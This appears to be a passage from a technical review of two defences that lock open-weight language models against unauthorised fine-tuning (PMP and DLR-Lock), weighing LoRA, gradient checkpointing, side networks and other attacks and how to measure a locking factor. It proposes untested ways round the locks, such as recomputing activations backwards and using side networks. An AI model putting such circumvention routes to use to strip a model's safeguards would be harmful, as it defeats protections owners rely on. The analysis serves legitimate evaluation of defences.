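| GPT-2 | Full fine-tuning | 51.2 | 44.2 | −7.0 |

PMP weakens the LoRA attack but does not stop it. On TinyLlama, a network with 1.1 billion weights, PMP lowered the attack's score by 7.6 points, but the result was still far above the untrained score and within a point of full fine-tuning on the same locked model. With its adapter, the locked model scored 72% on film reviews and 75% on spotting duplicate questions, compared with 81% and 82% for the unlocked model.

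The slightly smaller loss under LoRA is poor evidence that the lock hinders adapters less. The gap is 1.5 points on TinyLlama and almost nothing on GPT-2, and the experiments use only one random seed. Wang and colleagues also don't report the adapter rank, so a better-tuned adapter might lose less.

### A lock or a weaker model?

Wang and colleagues say that PMP preserves the model's original abilities, but the scores before fine-tuning can't show this, because two models that are both guessing will score similarly even if their underlying abilities differ. Both versions of TinyLlama scored about 51% on film reviews and on a question-answering task, where guessing gives about 50%. They scored between 33% and 37% on three-way judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%. On recognising paraphrases, the unlocked model scored 31.62%, exactly what a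 model would get by always giving the less common answer, while always giving the more common one would score 68.38%.

The models were also barely pretrained. TinyLlama received 20,000 updates, each on 32 sequences of 256 tokens, for a total of about 164 million tokens, or roughly one token for every seven weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 80 tokens per weight.

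This leaves open a simpler explanation for the results, that freezing 30% of the weights at random values produced a weaker pretrained model, which would also learn less from fine-tuning. In that case, PMP would have damaged the model without locking it. Comparing the two models' held-out loss on ordinary text before fine-tuning would test this directly, but the comparison of base models relies on GLUE.

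Two other results suggest that the mask has some effect of its own. When Wang and colleagues replaced the selected mask with a random one of the same size, the model became easier to fine-tune on most tasks, so the number of frozen weights can't be the whole explanation. Users who had the mask and trained only the weights inside it also did as well as or better than users who trained all the weights. Both groups started from the same released model, so a difference in pretraining can't explain any gap.

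However, even authorised users recovered only part of the lost performance, as one would expect if PMP both weakened the model and made it harder to train. Changing the learning rate or training for longer didn't close the gap for unauthorised users, but neither would repair a weaker model.

PMP's other weakness is that it relies on keeping the mask secret. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't identify the frozen weights from their gradients, because these overlap with the gradients of the other weights. But they assume the attacker doesn't know what share of the weights is frozen or how freezing affects the gradients, and Kerckhoffs's principle requires assuming a much stronger attacker. Their graph of the overlap also leaves out gradients close to zero, most of which they say belong to frozen weights. An adaptive attacker would check the weights with those gradients first, and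 wouldn't need to identify every frozen weight to do better than someone who trains all the weights.

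## Why does LoRA not make a DLR-locked model cheap to retrain?

DLR-Lock, from Sakamoto and colleagues, protects a model with long chains of thin layers, so it has no mask or key for an attacker to find, unlike PMP. These chains take far more memory and time to train than the original layers, but can run at close to the original speed on long inputs. LoRA is the usual remedy when training takes too much memory, but it mostly saves a different kind of memory from the kind this lock adds.

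### A deep chain in place of each MLP

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 blocks, each with an MLP that turns a vector of 1,024 numbers into another of the same length. The MLP widens the vector to 3,072 numbers with two separate matrices, passes one result through a non-linear function, multiplies the two together entry by entry, and narrows the product with a third matrix. DLR-Lock (the letters stand for "deep low-rank") replaces it with a chain of thin layers:

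$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\alpha_i\,U_i\,\sigma\big(V_i\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)\big)$$

Here h_i is the vector that enters layer i. RMSNorm rescales it to a standard size, V_i compresses it to r numbers, σ applies a smooth variant of ReLU, and U_i expands the result back to 1,024 numbers. The scalar α_i is trainable and starts at zero. Each layer adds its result to its own input. Without this addition, the error in copying an MLP was between 76 and 2,000 times as large.

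Sakamoto and colleagues make the chain just deep enough to have about as many weights as the MLP, which has 3 × 1,024 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. A thin layer with r = 32 has 66,561 weights, nearly all of them in its two matrices, so the chain has 141 layers.

The owner trains the chains in two phases. The first trains each chain separately for 500,000 steps on web text to reproduce the output of the MLP it will replace. Small errors in one block then feed into the next, so the model performs poorly once all 28 chains are in place. The second phase trains the chains together for 100,000 steps to match the original model's predictions, comparing only the 1,000 tokens to which the original assigns the highest probability. The attention matrices stay unchanged.

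This second phase needs a backward pass through the locked model, so the owner too has to do the extra computation the lock adds to training, though only once. The two phases together take about 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, roughly 40 times as many as fine-tuning the original model for the 5,000 steps used in the paper's main attacks.

| Qwen3-0.6B | Original | After phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
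| Perplexity on web text | 14.9 | 21.8 | 14.9 |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 21.5 | 182 | 23.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 40.3% | 31.1% | 36.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 33.7% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 63.8% | 62.6% | 63.8% |

The locked model is somewhat worse than the original, mostly on tests of knowledge. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the lock removed about 23% of the original's margin over guessing. It removed the same proportion from Qwen3-1.7B, which fell from 55.4% to 48.5%, and 31% from Qwen3-8B, which fell from 73.0% to 58.1%.

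Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the damage to lacking Qwen's training data and to using no more text in the second phase for the largest model than for the smallest. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is mostly about perplexity. Tripling the second phase brought the smallest model's WikiText perplexity back to 21.5, but they give no MMLU score for that run. Locking raised WikiText perplexity by only 5–7% in three models that they pretrained themselves and locked using the same corpus. Those models score close to guessing on MMLU with or without the lock, so we can't tell from them whether the knowledge MMLU tests survives locking.

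Ordinary users also get a slower model. The chain does about as much arithmetic as the MLP, but the GPU has to do it in 141 consecutive steps. In standard PyTorch, a forward pass on 8,192 tokens took 11.6 times as long as in the original model. Compiling the model and writing a custom GPU program for the chains reduced this to 1.98 times.

The slowdown is also smaller on longer inputs, because the lock does not change attention, which takes up a larger share of the time as inputs grow. With the special program, Qwen3-8B took 5.91 times as long to read a single input of 128 tokens, 3.46 times as long for 1,024 tokens and 1.21 times as long for 32,768. These figures cover only reading a prompt. Users may notice a larger slowdown when the model writes a reply, because producing one token at a time gives the GPU even less to do at once.

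### What LoRA saves and what it leaves

Training memory mainly holds the weights, their gradients, the optimiser state and the activations. LoRA mainly reduces the memory used by the gradients and optimiser state. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (Shi, Wei et al., 2025) found that these two together took less than 1 GB when fine-tuning LLaMA2-7B with LoRA. Activation memory grew with batch size and input length, and total memory use reached 64 GB in some configurations.

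For Qwen3-0.6B, LoRA can save at most about 7 GB of memory on gradients and optimiser state. Each trainable weight needs a gradient and Adam's two running averages, which take 12 bytes at four bytes each. That is 7.2 GB for all 596 million weights, compared with 55 MB for rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices, which have about 4.6 million trainable weights.

LoRA does save some activation memory too. In a frozen linear layer y = Wx, the gradient for x is Wᵀ times the gradient for y, so the backward pass needs W but can do without x. Normalisation is different. If s is the root mean square of the entries of h, and d is the length of h, then

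$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\left(\frac{h}{s}\right)=\frac{1}{s}\left(I-\frac{hh^{\top}}{d\,s^{2}}\right)$$

Because h appears on the right-hand side, the backward pass needs the layer's input even when all the layer's weights are frozen. The original MLP has one normalisation in front of it, but the chain has one in each of its 141 layers.

The main attacks used batches of four sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 8,192 tokens. Storing one vector of 1,024 numbers for every token at every layer, with two bytes per number, takes

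$$8{,}192\times 28\times 141\times 1{,}024\times 2\ \text{bytes}\approx 66\ \text{GB}$$

The 32 compressed numbers in each layer bring this to 68 GB, close to the paper's estimate of about 70 GB. By the same accounting, training the chains' own weights would take about 203 GB of activation memory, so freezing them saves two thirds of it. But the remaining activations alone still take far more memory than the 37.6 GB that full fine-tuning of the unlocked model needed in total on the same batch. Sakamoto and colleagues tried LoRA on the attention matrices without other memory-saving measures, and every run exhausted the memory of an 80 GB GPU during the forward pass.

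An attacker can avoid that failure by processing one sequence at a time and summing the gradients from four. This gives the same update and cuts the stored activations to about 17 GB, though the GPU may run less efficiently on smaller batches. On larger models, even one sequence may not fit. Qwen3-8B has 36 blocks of width 4,096, and its locked version has 143 layers per chain, so a single sequence of 2,048 tokens would need about 86 GB.

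### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing stores only some of the activations and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) showed how to train an n-layer network with memory proportional to √n and one extra forward pass. The method reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer image network from 48 GB to 7 GB.

With checkpointing, an attacker could store only the input to each of the 28 chains in the locked Qwen3-0.6B and recompute one chain at a time. They would hold at most 28 + 141 = 169 vectors per token at once instead of 3,948, which reduces the 66 GB to under 3 GB. In the paper's measurements, checkpointing lowered the peak for full fine-tuning of the locked model to 31.8 GB, less than the unlocked model's 37.6 GB. The attacker therefore mainly needs more time rather than more memory.

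Recomputation adds a modest amount of work if only arithmetic is counted. For each weight and token, a forward pass takes about two operations. The backward pass takes two more to carry the gradient to the previous layer and two to compute the weight's own gradient. Recomputation adds another two, so full fine-tuning goes from six operations to eight. LoRA skips nearly all the weight gradients, so it takes about four operations without recomputation and six with it. An attacker who uses LoRA with checkpointing on the locked model therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as someone who fully fine-tunes the unlocked model without recomputation.

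Measurements on ordinary models also suggest that LoRA saves less time than memory. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues processed 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU with LoRA, compared with 32.5 for full fine-tuning. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on sequences of 8,192 tokens across eight GPUs:

| Method | Total memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 292.8 GB | 301.5 minutes |
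| Full fine-tuning with checkpointing | 193.1 GB | 372.4 minutes |
| LoRA with checkpointing | 148.9 GB | 344.6 minutes |

Checkpointing cut memory by a third and added 24% to the time. Switching to LoRA then saved another 23% of the memory but only 7% of the time.

A DLR-locked model trains much more slowly than its operation count suggests, because the GPU spends much of its time starting thousands of small calculations and moving their results in and out of memory. A full training step on 8,192 tokens took 221 milliseconds for the unlocked Qwen3-0.6B and 5,330 milliseconds for the locked model, or 24 times as long. After compilation, the times were 190 and 998 milliseconds, a ratio of 5.3. These timings are for full fine-tuning. LoRA would skip some of the work, but the gradient would still have to pass back through every chain between the loss and an adapter.

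Sakamoto and colleagues argue that attackers can't speed up the backward pass as much as owners can speed up the forward pass. The owner's program keeps h in the GPU's fast on-chip memory between layers, but the owner doesn't supply a version for training. An attacker who wrote one would still have to move a full-width vector to and from slower memory for every layer.

That last step may be avoidable. Each layer changes h only by adding α_i U_i σ(z_i), where z_i = V_i RMSNorm(h_i) has just 32 entries. An attacker could store z_i instead of h_i and then work backwards from the end of the chain:

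$$h_i=h_{i+1}-\alpha_i\,U_i\,\sigma(z_i)$$

In the example above, this would take about 2 GB instead of 66 GB and would repeat only about half of each layer's arithmetic. Rounding errors would build up, so the attacker might need to keep h in higher precision or save a full copy every few layers. The paper doesn't test this approach, which wouldn't shorten the chain. But the approach suggests that normalisation alone doesn't force an attacker to store a full-width vector for every layer.

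Approximate methods could reduce the work further. In *Know What You Need*, Ahmed and Oyallon (2026) recomputed only the most important two thirds of the feed-forward components in a 488-million-parameter Llama model, which raised its perplexity by 1.7%.

### Adapters inside the chain

An attacker might want to adapt the chains themselves, especially since Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works better on MLP blocks than on attention. But the chain's matrices are already thin. A rank-16 adapter on a 1,024 × 32 matrix has

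$$16\times(1{,}024+32)=16{,}896$$

parameters, compared with 32,768 in the matrix itself. Adapting both matrices in every layer of all 28 chains would mean training 133 million numbers, about half as many as the chains contain. At 12 bytes each, this saves only about 1.6 GB compared with training the chains directly.

Choosing a lower rank solves the size problem. Rank-1 adapters on every matrix in the chains would have about 8.3 million parameters, and many small changes in successive layers can add up to a large one, as Zeng and Lee proved for linear networks. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that the adapters are nearly as large as the matrices, which is true at moderate ranks but doesn't rule out using lower ranks.

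Activation memory is harder to reduce. According to *CARE-LoRA* (2026), training the first of an adapter's two matrices requires the full input to the adapted layer during the backward pass. For an adapter on V_i, that input is the normalised vector of 1,024 numbers, which a frozen layer wouldn't need to store. Adapting every V_i in the chain can therefore nearly double the stored activations unless the attacker recomputes them. Freezing the adapter's first matrix and training only the second avoids this, because the backward pass then needs only as many numbers per token as the adapter's rank.

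### Shortening the backward pass

The gradient has to travel back only as far as the earliest adapter. If an attacker put adapters in only the last seven of the 28 blocks, the backward pass would cross seven chains, and the stored activations would fall from 66 GB to about 17 GB without recomputation. The earlier blocks would stay unchanged, which might limit what the model could learn. An attacker could also, more crudely, block the gradient inside each chain. Earlier adapters would still get a gradient through the connections that bypass the chains, but Sakamoto and colleagues point out that this gradient is biased because it leaves out the chains' contribution.

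Another way to store fewer activations is to send the gradient through only some of the tokens. Kowsher and Chen run the forward pass on the whole sequence but store activations for only a chosen subset of positions. With LoRA on LLaMA-3-8B, using 2,500 of the 8,192 positions raised perplexity only from 9.18 to 9.23. This could suit an attack on DLR-Lock, because DLR-Lock's chains process each token separately. If it worked as well there, it would cut the chains' stored activations by about 70%.

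Shi and colleagues keep all the positions but store a low-rank approximation of the activations, which used about 80% less activation memory than ordinary LoRA at similar accuracy.

Side networks avoid the backward pass through the locked model. In *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025), a small trainable network runs alongside the frozen model and takes the frozen model's intermediate results as input, and the gradient flows only through the small network. This halved peak memory compared with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights, and made it possible to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a 12 GB GPU without checkpointing. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 61.2% before fine-tuning, 68.9% after fine-tuning with a side network, and 70.4% after fine-tuning with QLoRA.

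A side network attacking DLR-Lock would need only forward passes through the chains, which the owner has taken care to make fast. Neither the extra activation memory nor the slow backward pass would affect it much, so a side network is probably the most important adapter attack missing from Sakamoto and colleagues' tests. Without such a test, it remains unclear how well a side network would learn from a locked model.

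### Is depth what makes the model hard to retrain?

Even if an attacker could avoid the extra memory and time, the locked model might still learn less from fine-tuning. To test whether this depends on depth, Sakamoto and colleagues locked a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had pretrained themselves in eight different ways. The deepest version had 142 layers per chain with r = 64, and the shallowest had a single layer with r = 9,216. All eight had about the same number of weights, and their WikiText perplexities before the attack were between 19.0 and 19.4, compared with 18.2 for the original model.

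They then fully fine-tuned every version on WikiText-103 three times. All eight loss curves fell within a narrow band and levelled off clearly above the unlocked baseline. The single-layer replacement resisted fine-tuning as well as the 142-layer one, although each training step took much less time. Depth therefore explains the extra memory and time but not the higher loss.

Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the higher loss to the changed architecture, since the rest of the model had developed alongside the original MLPs. This fits the results, but the replacement MLPs were also trained on only about 3 billion tokens over the two phases, whereas the original model was pretrained on 140 billion. An experiment could separate these effects by using the same two phases to train new MLPs with the original architecture. If fine-tuning that model also levelled off at a higher loss, the short retraining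 would be a better explanation than the architecture.

The result makes shallow chains attractive to an owner. On Qwen3-8B, chains of 17 layers slowed prompt processing by 2–9%, compared with 22–135% for chains of 143 layers. But shallow chains also avoid most of the extra activation memory that training would need, so each LoRA step would take only slightly more resources than on an ordinary model.

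The depth test used only full fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether LoRA would also level off at a higher loss on these shallow versions. The paper's LoRA attack targeted the 141-layer version of Qwen3-0.6B and ended with a higher held-out loss than the unlocked baseline.

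## What did held-out loss show when LoRA was tried on a DLR-locked model?

For that attack, Sakamoto and colleagues froze the chains and every original weight, and put rank-16 adapters on the four attention matrices in each of the 28 blocks. These adapters have about 4.6 million trainable parameters, less than 1% of the number of weights in the model. They trained the adapters to predict the next token in WikiText-103 for 5,000 steps on fresh batches of 8,192 tokens, about 41 million tokens in total, with a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers the learning rate.

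The LoRA runs used five learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.003, with three random seeds for each. They used gradient checkpointing to avoid running out of memory.

LoRA's lowest held-out loss was 2.638, at a learning rate of 0.0003. The loss was higher at the rates on either side, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain much of the result. Full fine-tuning reached 2.499 on the same locked model and 2.337 on the unlocked model, each at the best rate tested.

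| Held-out loss on WikiText-103 (perplexity in brackets) | Unlocked Qwen3-0.6B | DLR-locked Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 3.07 (21.5) | about 3.15 (23.4) |
| After LoRA on attention | not reported | 2.638 (14.0) |
| After full fine-tuning | 2.337 (10.4) | 2.499 (12.2) |

On the locked model, LoRA took less time than full fine-tuning, but it was still far slower than full fine-tuning of the unlocked model.

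At a learning rate of 0.0001, full fine-tuning of the locked model diverged but LoRA did not. This is weak evidence that adapters avoid the lock's instability, because LoRA normally works best at about ten times the learning rate for full fine-tuning. LoRA at 0.0001 is therefore more comparable to full fine-tuning at 0.00001, where the locked model was also stable. LoRA's best rate here was 0.0003, which is also ten times the highest tested rate at which full fine-tuning of the locked model stayed stable (0.00003).

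### LoRA's share of the baseline's improvement

One way to judge the attack is to divide the improvement it achieved on the locked model by the improvement that full fine-tuning achieved on the unlocked one:

$$\frac{3.15-2.638}{3.07-2.337}\approx 0.70$$

By this measure, LoRA achieved about 70% of the baseline's improvement. The same calculation gives about 89% for full fine-tuning of the locked model.

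These estimates are rough because the starting losses are the logarithms of perplexities that Sakamoto and colleagues measured in a separate test of the two models, and they don't say whether that test used the same held-out sample as the fine-tuning runs. The uncertainty probably doesn't matter much. If both starting losses were too high or too low by 0.1, LoRA's share would be between 66% and 74%, and full fine-tuning's would be between 88% and 91%.

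The locked model started from a worse loss, so it had more room to improve. LoRA closed 63% of the gap between the locked model's starting loss and the baseline's final loss, while full fine-tuning closed 80%.

The adapter changed the model substantially. After the attack, the locked model had a perplexity of 14.0 on Wikipedia text, much better than the original model's 21.5 before any fine-tuning. An attacker who only wanted to improve on the original model at this task would have succeeded.

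Some of that improvement probably came from learning WikiText-103's odd formatting, which has spaces before punctuation marks and special symbols around hyphens. A model can lower its loss a good deal just by learning these conventions, so the improvement is weak evidence that the attacker could teach the locked model an unfamiliar subject.

The missing 30% may also take more than 30% of the training. In its own experiments, Thinking Machines Lab found that loss fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the baseline's loss fell this way from step 50 to step 5,000, it would have completed 70% of its fall by about step 1,260, and the last 30% would have taken the remaining three quarters of the training.

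### How much of the gap did the lock cause?

LoRA on the locked model finished with a held-out loss 0.301 above the baseline. Full fine-tuning of the locked model finished 0.162 above the baseline, 0.139 lower than LoRA. The 0.162 can be attributed to the lock and the 0.139 to LoRA only if the lock hinders LoRA exactly as much as it hinders full fine-tuning.

Sakamoto and colleagues do not report LoRA results for the unlocked model, which are needed to check this assumption. Without them, the gap of 0.301 mixes the effect of the lock with the limits of a small adapter on the attention matrices. Wang and colleagues included this control when they tested PMP.

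The interpretation depends on what loss the same adapter would reach on the unlocked model. If it reached 2.337, matching full fine-tuning, the lock would account for the whole gap and would hinder LoRA nearly twice as much as full fine-tuning. If it reached only 2.60, the lock would account for less than 0.04, and LoRA would have avoided most of the lock's effect on the final loss.

In a case between these, LoRA's held-out loss would be higher than full fine-tuning's by the same 0.139 on both models. The adapter would then reach a loss of 2.476 on the unlocked model, a perplexity of 11.9. LoRA would have improved the locked model 87% as much as the unlocked one, almost the same as the 89% for full fine-tuning.

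The part of the gap that appears under full fine-tuning is better established. When Sakamoto and colleagues repeated those runs without gradually lowering the learning rate, the locked model's best loss was still 0.14 to 0.16 above the unlocked model's at the two rates where it trained well. They didn't repeat the LoRA runs this way.

The lock could plausibly hinder attention adapters in particular, because an adapter on an attention matrix changes the input to the following MLP, so part of its effect passes through that MLP. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) measured this by intervening on the output of one block at a time in models with adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. The MLP blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect on the model's predictions.

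The chains in a DLR-locked model learned to imitate the MLPs on activations from ordinary text, and they may imitate them less accurately on the activations an adapter produces. If so, the adapter would have less predictable effects than on the original model. Nobody has tested this possible explanation on a locked model.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on ordinary models

Research on ordinary models can help estimate what the missing run would have shown. Training on plain text such as WikiText resembles a short period of continued pretraining, where LoRA tends to do relatively badly. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, both for continued pretraining and for instruction tuning. Adapters of rank 256 matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning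 but not for continued pretraining. However, Biderman and colleagues trained on billions of tokens, so their adapters had much more to learn than the ones in the DLR-Lock test.

Whether 41 million tokens are too many for an adapter with 4.6 million parameters is hard to say. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured adapter capacity by training models on random tokens, which they could only predict by memorising them. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, adapters on the attention matrices stored about 2 bits per trainable parameter. At that rate, the adapters in the DLR-Lock attack could store about 9 million bits. Even at the baseline's final loss, the training text contains about

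$$41\text{ million}\times\frac{2.337}{\ln 2}\approx 138\text{ million bits}$$

The adapters were therefore far too small to memorise the text. But lowering held-out loss doesn't require memorising it, and Thinking Machines Lab notes that this kind of calculation overestimates the capacity needed for learning that generalises. Nobody yet has a good way to estimate how much capacity such learning needs.

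Adapter placement is a better-supported reason to expect a shortfall. Thinking Machines Lab found that attention-only adapters were at a disadvantage even when the training set was small, and that adding attention adapters to a model that already had MLP adapters didn't help. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports a similar result from a 2023 study by Dettmers and colleagues. On LLaMA 7B, adapters on the query and value matrices alone fell short of full fine-tuning, while adapters on every linear layer matched it.

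Tan and colleagues found the same pattern with random tokens. On the small model, MLP adapters stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and attention adapters of about the same size stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is close in size to the model in the DLR-Lock attack, the figures were 2.27 and 0.53 after shorter training. The researchers suggest that an MLP adapter changes a token's activations directly, whereas an attention adapter has to act through averages over earlier tokens.

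The evidence on placement is mixed. Hu and colleagues matched the performance of full fine-tuning on GPT-3 with adapters on the attention matrices alone, and *PLoP* (2025) cites an earlier recommendation to start with attention and add the MLPs later. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a measure of the initial gradients to choose one matrix for a single adapter. That adapter had 0.7% as many trainable parameters as the usual arrangement but did better on average across instruction-following, mathematics, coding and conversation. So an attention-only adapter doesn't always do badly, but it was a questionable choice for the only LoRA test of a lock.

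LoRA's performance also depends on what it has to learn. In *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tuned both methods on three tasks and three small models. The table gives the full fine-tuning score, then the best LoRA score across ranks 8 to 128.

| Task | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning altered facts | 65.50 / 60.77 | 74.95 / 70.78 | 76.54 / 70.85 |
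| Medical exam questions | 42.15 / 46.19 | 55.39 / 57.66 | 59.55 / 61.85 |
| Writing database queries | 72.76 / 71.93 | 74.81 / 74.39 | 75.06 / 75.23 |

Full fine-tuning was clearly better at teaching the models altered facts, LoRA was better on medical questions, and the two methods differed little on database queries. Most of these results are single scores, and choosing the best of five ranks slightly favours LoRA.

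Some of the results that show LoRA matching full fine-tuning may also overstate LoRA's performance. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* describes a 2022 study which found that earlier comparisons had used the same data to choose the best version of a model and to report its score. With separate data for each and 10 to 20 seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

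The same adapter would probably have finished above 2.337 on the unlocked Qwen3-0.6B, so the lock probably didn't cause the whole gap. We can't estimate how much of the gap it caused from the studies, because most of them measure task accuracy or memorisation on other models instead of held-out loss on WikiText.

### Was attention the attacker's choice?

Even if attention-only placement explains much of the shortfall, the lock may be partly responsible for that placement. On an unlocked model, an attacker could also put adapters on the MLPs, which the evidence above suggests would usually work better. A DLR-locked model replaces the MLPs with thin chains that are much less suitable for adapters.

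The missing control could be run in two ways. Training the same attention-only adapter on the unlocked model would isolate how much the lock reduces what a given adapter can learn. Training the best adapter available for the unlocked model would also include the effect of losing the usual placement, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. In the second comparison, the lock could look effective even if attention adapters trained equally well on both models.

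Tan and colleagues also provide some evidence that the frozen network need not limit an adapter much. They attached adapters to a model with random weights and let training adjust the overall scale of its outputs. A rank-16 adapter then stored 3.23 bits per parameter, compared with 2.96 on a pretrained model with the same adjustment. If a random network can support that much storage, it seems unlikely that a DLR-locked model, which still works well, would greatly reduce it. However, lowering held-out loss draws on what the network has already learned, unlike storing random tokens, so the lock could still make useful learning harder.

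### What remains untested

Sakamoto and colleagues reported LoRA results for only one locked copy of a 600-million-parameter model, one kind of training text and one adapter rank, 16. A higher rank might help, but improvement isn't guaranteed. When Tang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-3B altered facts, it scored 70.56 with rank 8, 61.32 with rank 32 and 70.85 with rank 128.

The rank of the weight changes from full fine-tuning is also a poor guide to the rank an adapter needs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that capturing 90% of the variance in those changes takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter, but much of that variance may contribute little to performance. Tang and colleagues reduced the changes in a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to rank 128. This discarded 45% to 64% of the changes' squared size in a typical matrix, depending on the task, but the model lost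 only 8.5% to 14.7% of its gain from fine-tuning.

Adapters inside the chains also remain untested, including very low-rank ones that would avoid the problem of size. The LoRA variants that Yang and colleagues survey are untested too. AdaLoRA moves rank between matrices during training based on their importance, and DoRA trains the magnitude of the weights separately from their direction. VeRA shares frozen matrices across layers and trains only scaling vectors, so it has even fewer trainable parameters than LoRA. These variants might learn more or less than LoRA, but with adapters throughout the network they would train about as slowly as LoRA does.

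Results on larger models could differ as well. Full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001 made the locked Qwen3-0.6B diverge, but the locked Qwen3-1.7B recovered from a brief spike in its loss and did better at that rate than at any other tested. Sakamoto and colleagues didn't test LoRA on the larger model, so it is unclear whether LoRA's shortfall would grow or shrink.

The choice of training text may matter most. Sakamoto and colleagues also took models they had pretrained and compared full fine-tuning on other data with and without the lock. The locked models' best losses were only 0.022 to 0.045 higher than the unlocked models' for instruction-following, and 0.061 to 0.105 higher for mathematical reasoning on fresh text. For source code, the difference was too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

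When trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the locked and unlocked models reached 90% accuracy within ten training steps of each other at all three sizes. The researchers suggest that pretrained models already compute most of what this task requires, so fine-tuning has to change little besides the output. Since a small adapter should do comparatively well on such a task, the WikiText experiment may underestimate how much LoRA can achieve on a locked model when the attacker wants only a narrow capability.

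## How should an adapter attack be measured, and against what?

A lock can look strong on one measure and useless on another, and researchers don't all use the same one. Some report training steps, while others report tokens, GPU time or the loss after a fixed amount of training. In the film-review test, the smallest locked model needed only six more steps than the unlocked baseline, but each step was so slow that the whole run took 29 times as much GPU time.

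### The locking factor

Sakamoto and colleagues propose comparing costs at equal performance. Let C(m → p) be the cost of the cheapest procedure that brings model m to performance p on some task. A lock has locking factor κ if

$$C(\text{locked}\to p)\;\ge\;\kappa\,C(\text{unlocked}\to p)$$

for every task and every value of p, with cost in GPU-hours. This is a demanding standard. A lock that makes one task a hundred times as expensive and leaves another unchanged has a locking factor of 1.

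An experiment can show that a procedure works with a given amount of resources, but not that it is the most efficient one. The estimated locking factor therefore falls if someone finds a more efficient attack on the locked model, and rises if someone finds a more efficient way to fine-tune the unlocked model. LoRA is often the most efficient way to fine-tune an ordinary model, so the baseline needs LoRA runs too. Sakamoto and colleagues reported final losses for their LoRA attack on DLR-Lock but no LoRA runs on the unlocked model, so their results don't give a locking factor for that attack.

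The attack's compute also includes any failed runs in a search over learning rates, batch sizes or sequence lengths. Suppose the unlocked model takes one GPU-hour with published settings and the locked model takes five with the right settings. The ratio is 5 for an attacker who knows those settings, but 20 for one who needs four full runs to find them. The extra factor of four disappears if the unlocked model needs the same search, or if somebody publishes good settings for the locked one. Sakamoto and colleagues' ratios for full fine-tuning leave out the search, so they apply to an attacker who already knows the right learning rate.

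### One experiment, several ratios

After 5,000 steps of full fine-tuning on WikiText-103, the locked Qwen3-0.6B had a loss of 2.499, which was 0.162 above the baseline's. A gap at a fixed training budget is hard to interpret, because the locked model might close it with a few more minutes of training or might never close it.

The result is easier to interpret at equal loss. The unlocked model reached a loss of 2.499 with about 8.5 million tokens instead of 41 million, or 4.8 times fewer. This may understate the difference, because the unlocked run's learning-rate schedule was planned for all 5,000 steps and its rate was still high when it passed 2.499. A run planned to end there would probably have needed fewer tokens.

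The locked model also has to recompute activations at this batch size, which raises the arithmetic per token by a third. Sakamoto and colleagues multiply the two factors to get 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4, and say that no implementation can go below this. That isn't quite right for a model this small. By the memory estimates given earlier, a single sequence would need only about 51 GB of activations, so an attacker could process one sequence at a time on an 80 GB GPU and skip the recomputation.

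If the attacker used LoRA on both models, the multiplier for recomputation would be about 1.5 instead of 4/3, because LoRA does less arithmetic apart from the recomputation.

The locked model took 109 times as much GPU time to reach the same loss. This is roughly the product of two factors: it needed 4.8 times as many tokens, and each step took 24 times as long in standard PyTorch. Sakamoto and colleagues treat 109 as an upper bound because an attacker can compile the model. With compilation, a locked step takes 5.3 times as long, so the ratio would be about 25.

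All these figures, from 4.8 to 109, describe the same pair of training runs at the same target. The experiment sets no upper limit on the ratio for targets below 2.499, because the locked model never got that low. A plot of training effort against performance for both models would therefore be more informative than any single ratio.

Steps alone are the least useful measure, because one step can cover a few short examples or thousands of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues found it hard to compare fine-tuning attacks across papers because the papers use different models, data, input lengths, batch sizes and other settings. They could only list the most steps and examples each paper had tried, not the number an attack needs. According to Hossain and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but when other researchers attack the same kinds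 of defence, the best withstand only several hundred.

### DLR-Lock by task and model size

Sakamoto and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes, locked them, and fully fine-tuned the locked and unlocked versions on six kinds of data. The table shows the tokens and GPU time the locked models needed to reach a target, as multiples of what the unlocked models needed. The target was the locked model's own best loss, except on film reviews, where it was 90% accuracy.

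| Fine-tuning data | Tokens, 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | GPU time, 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 62 | 48 | 40 |
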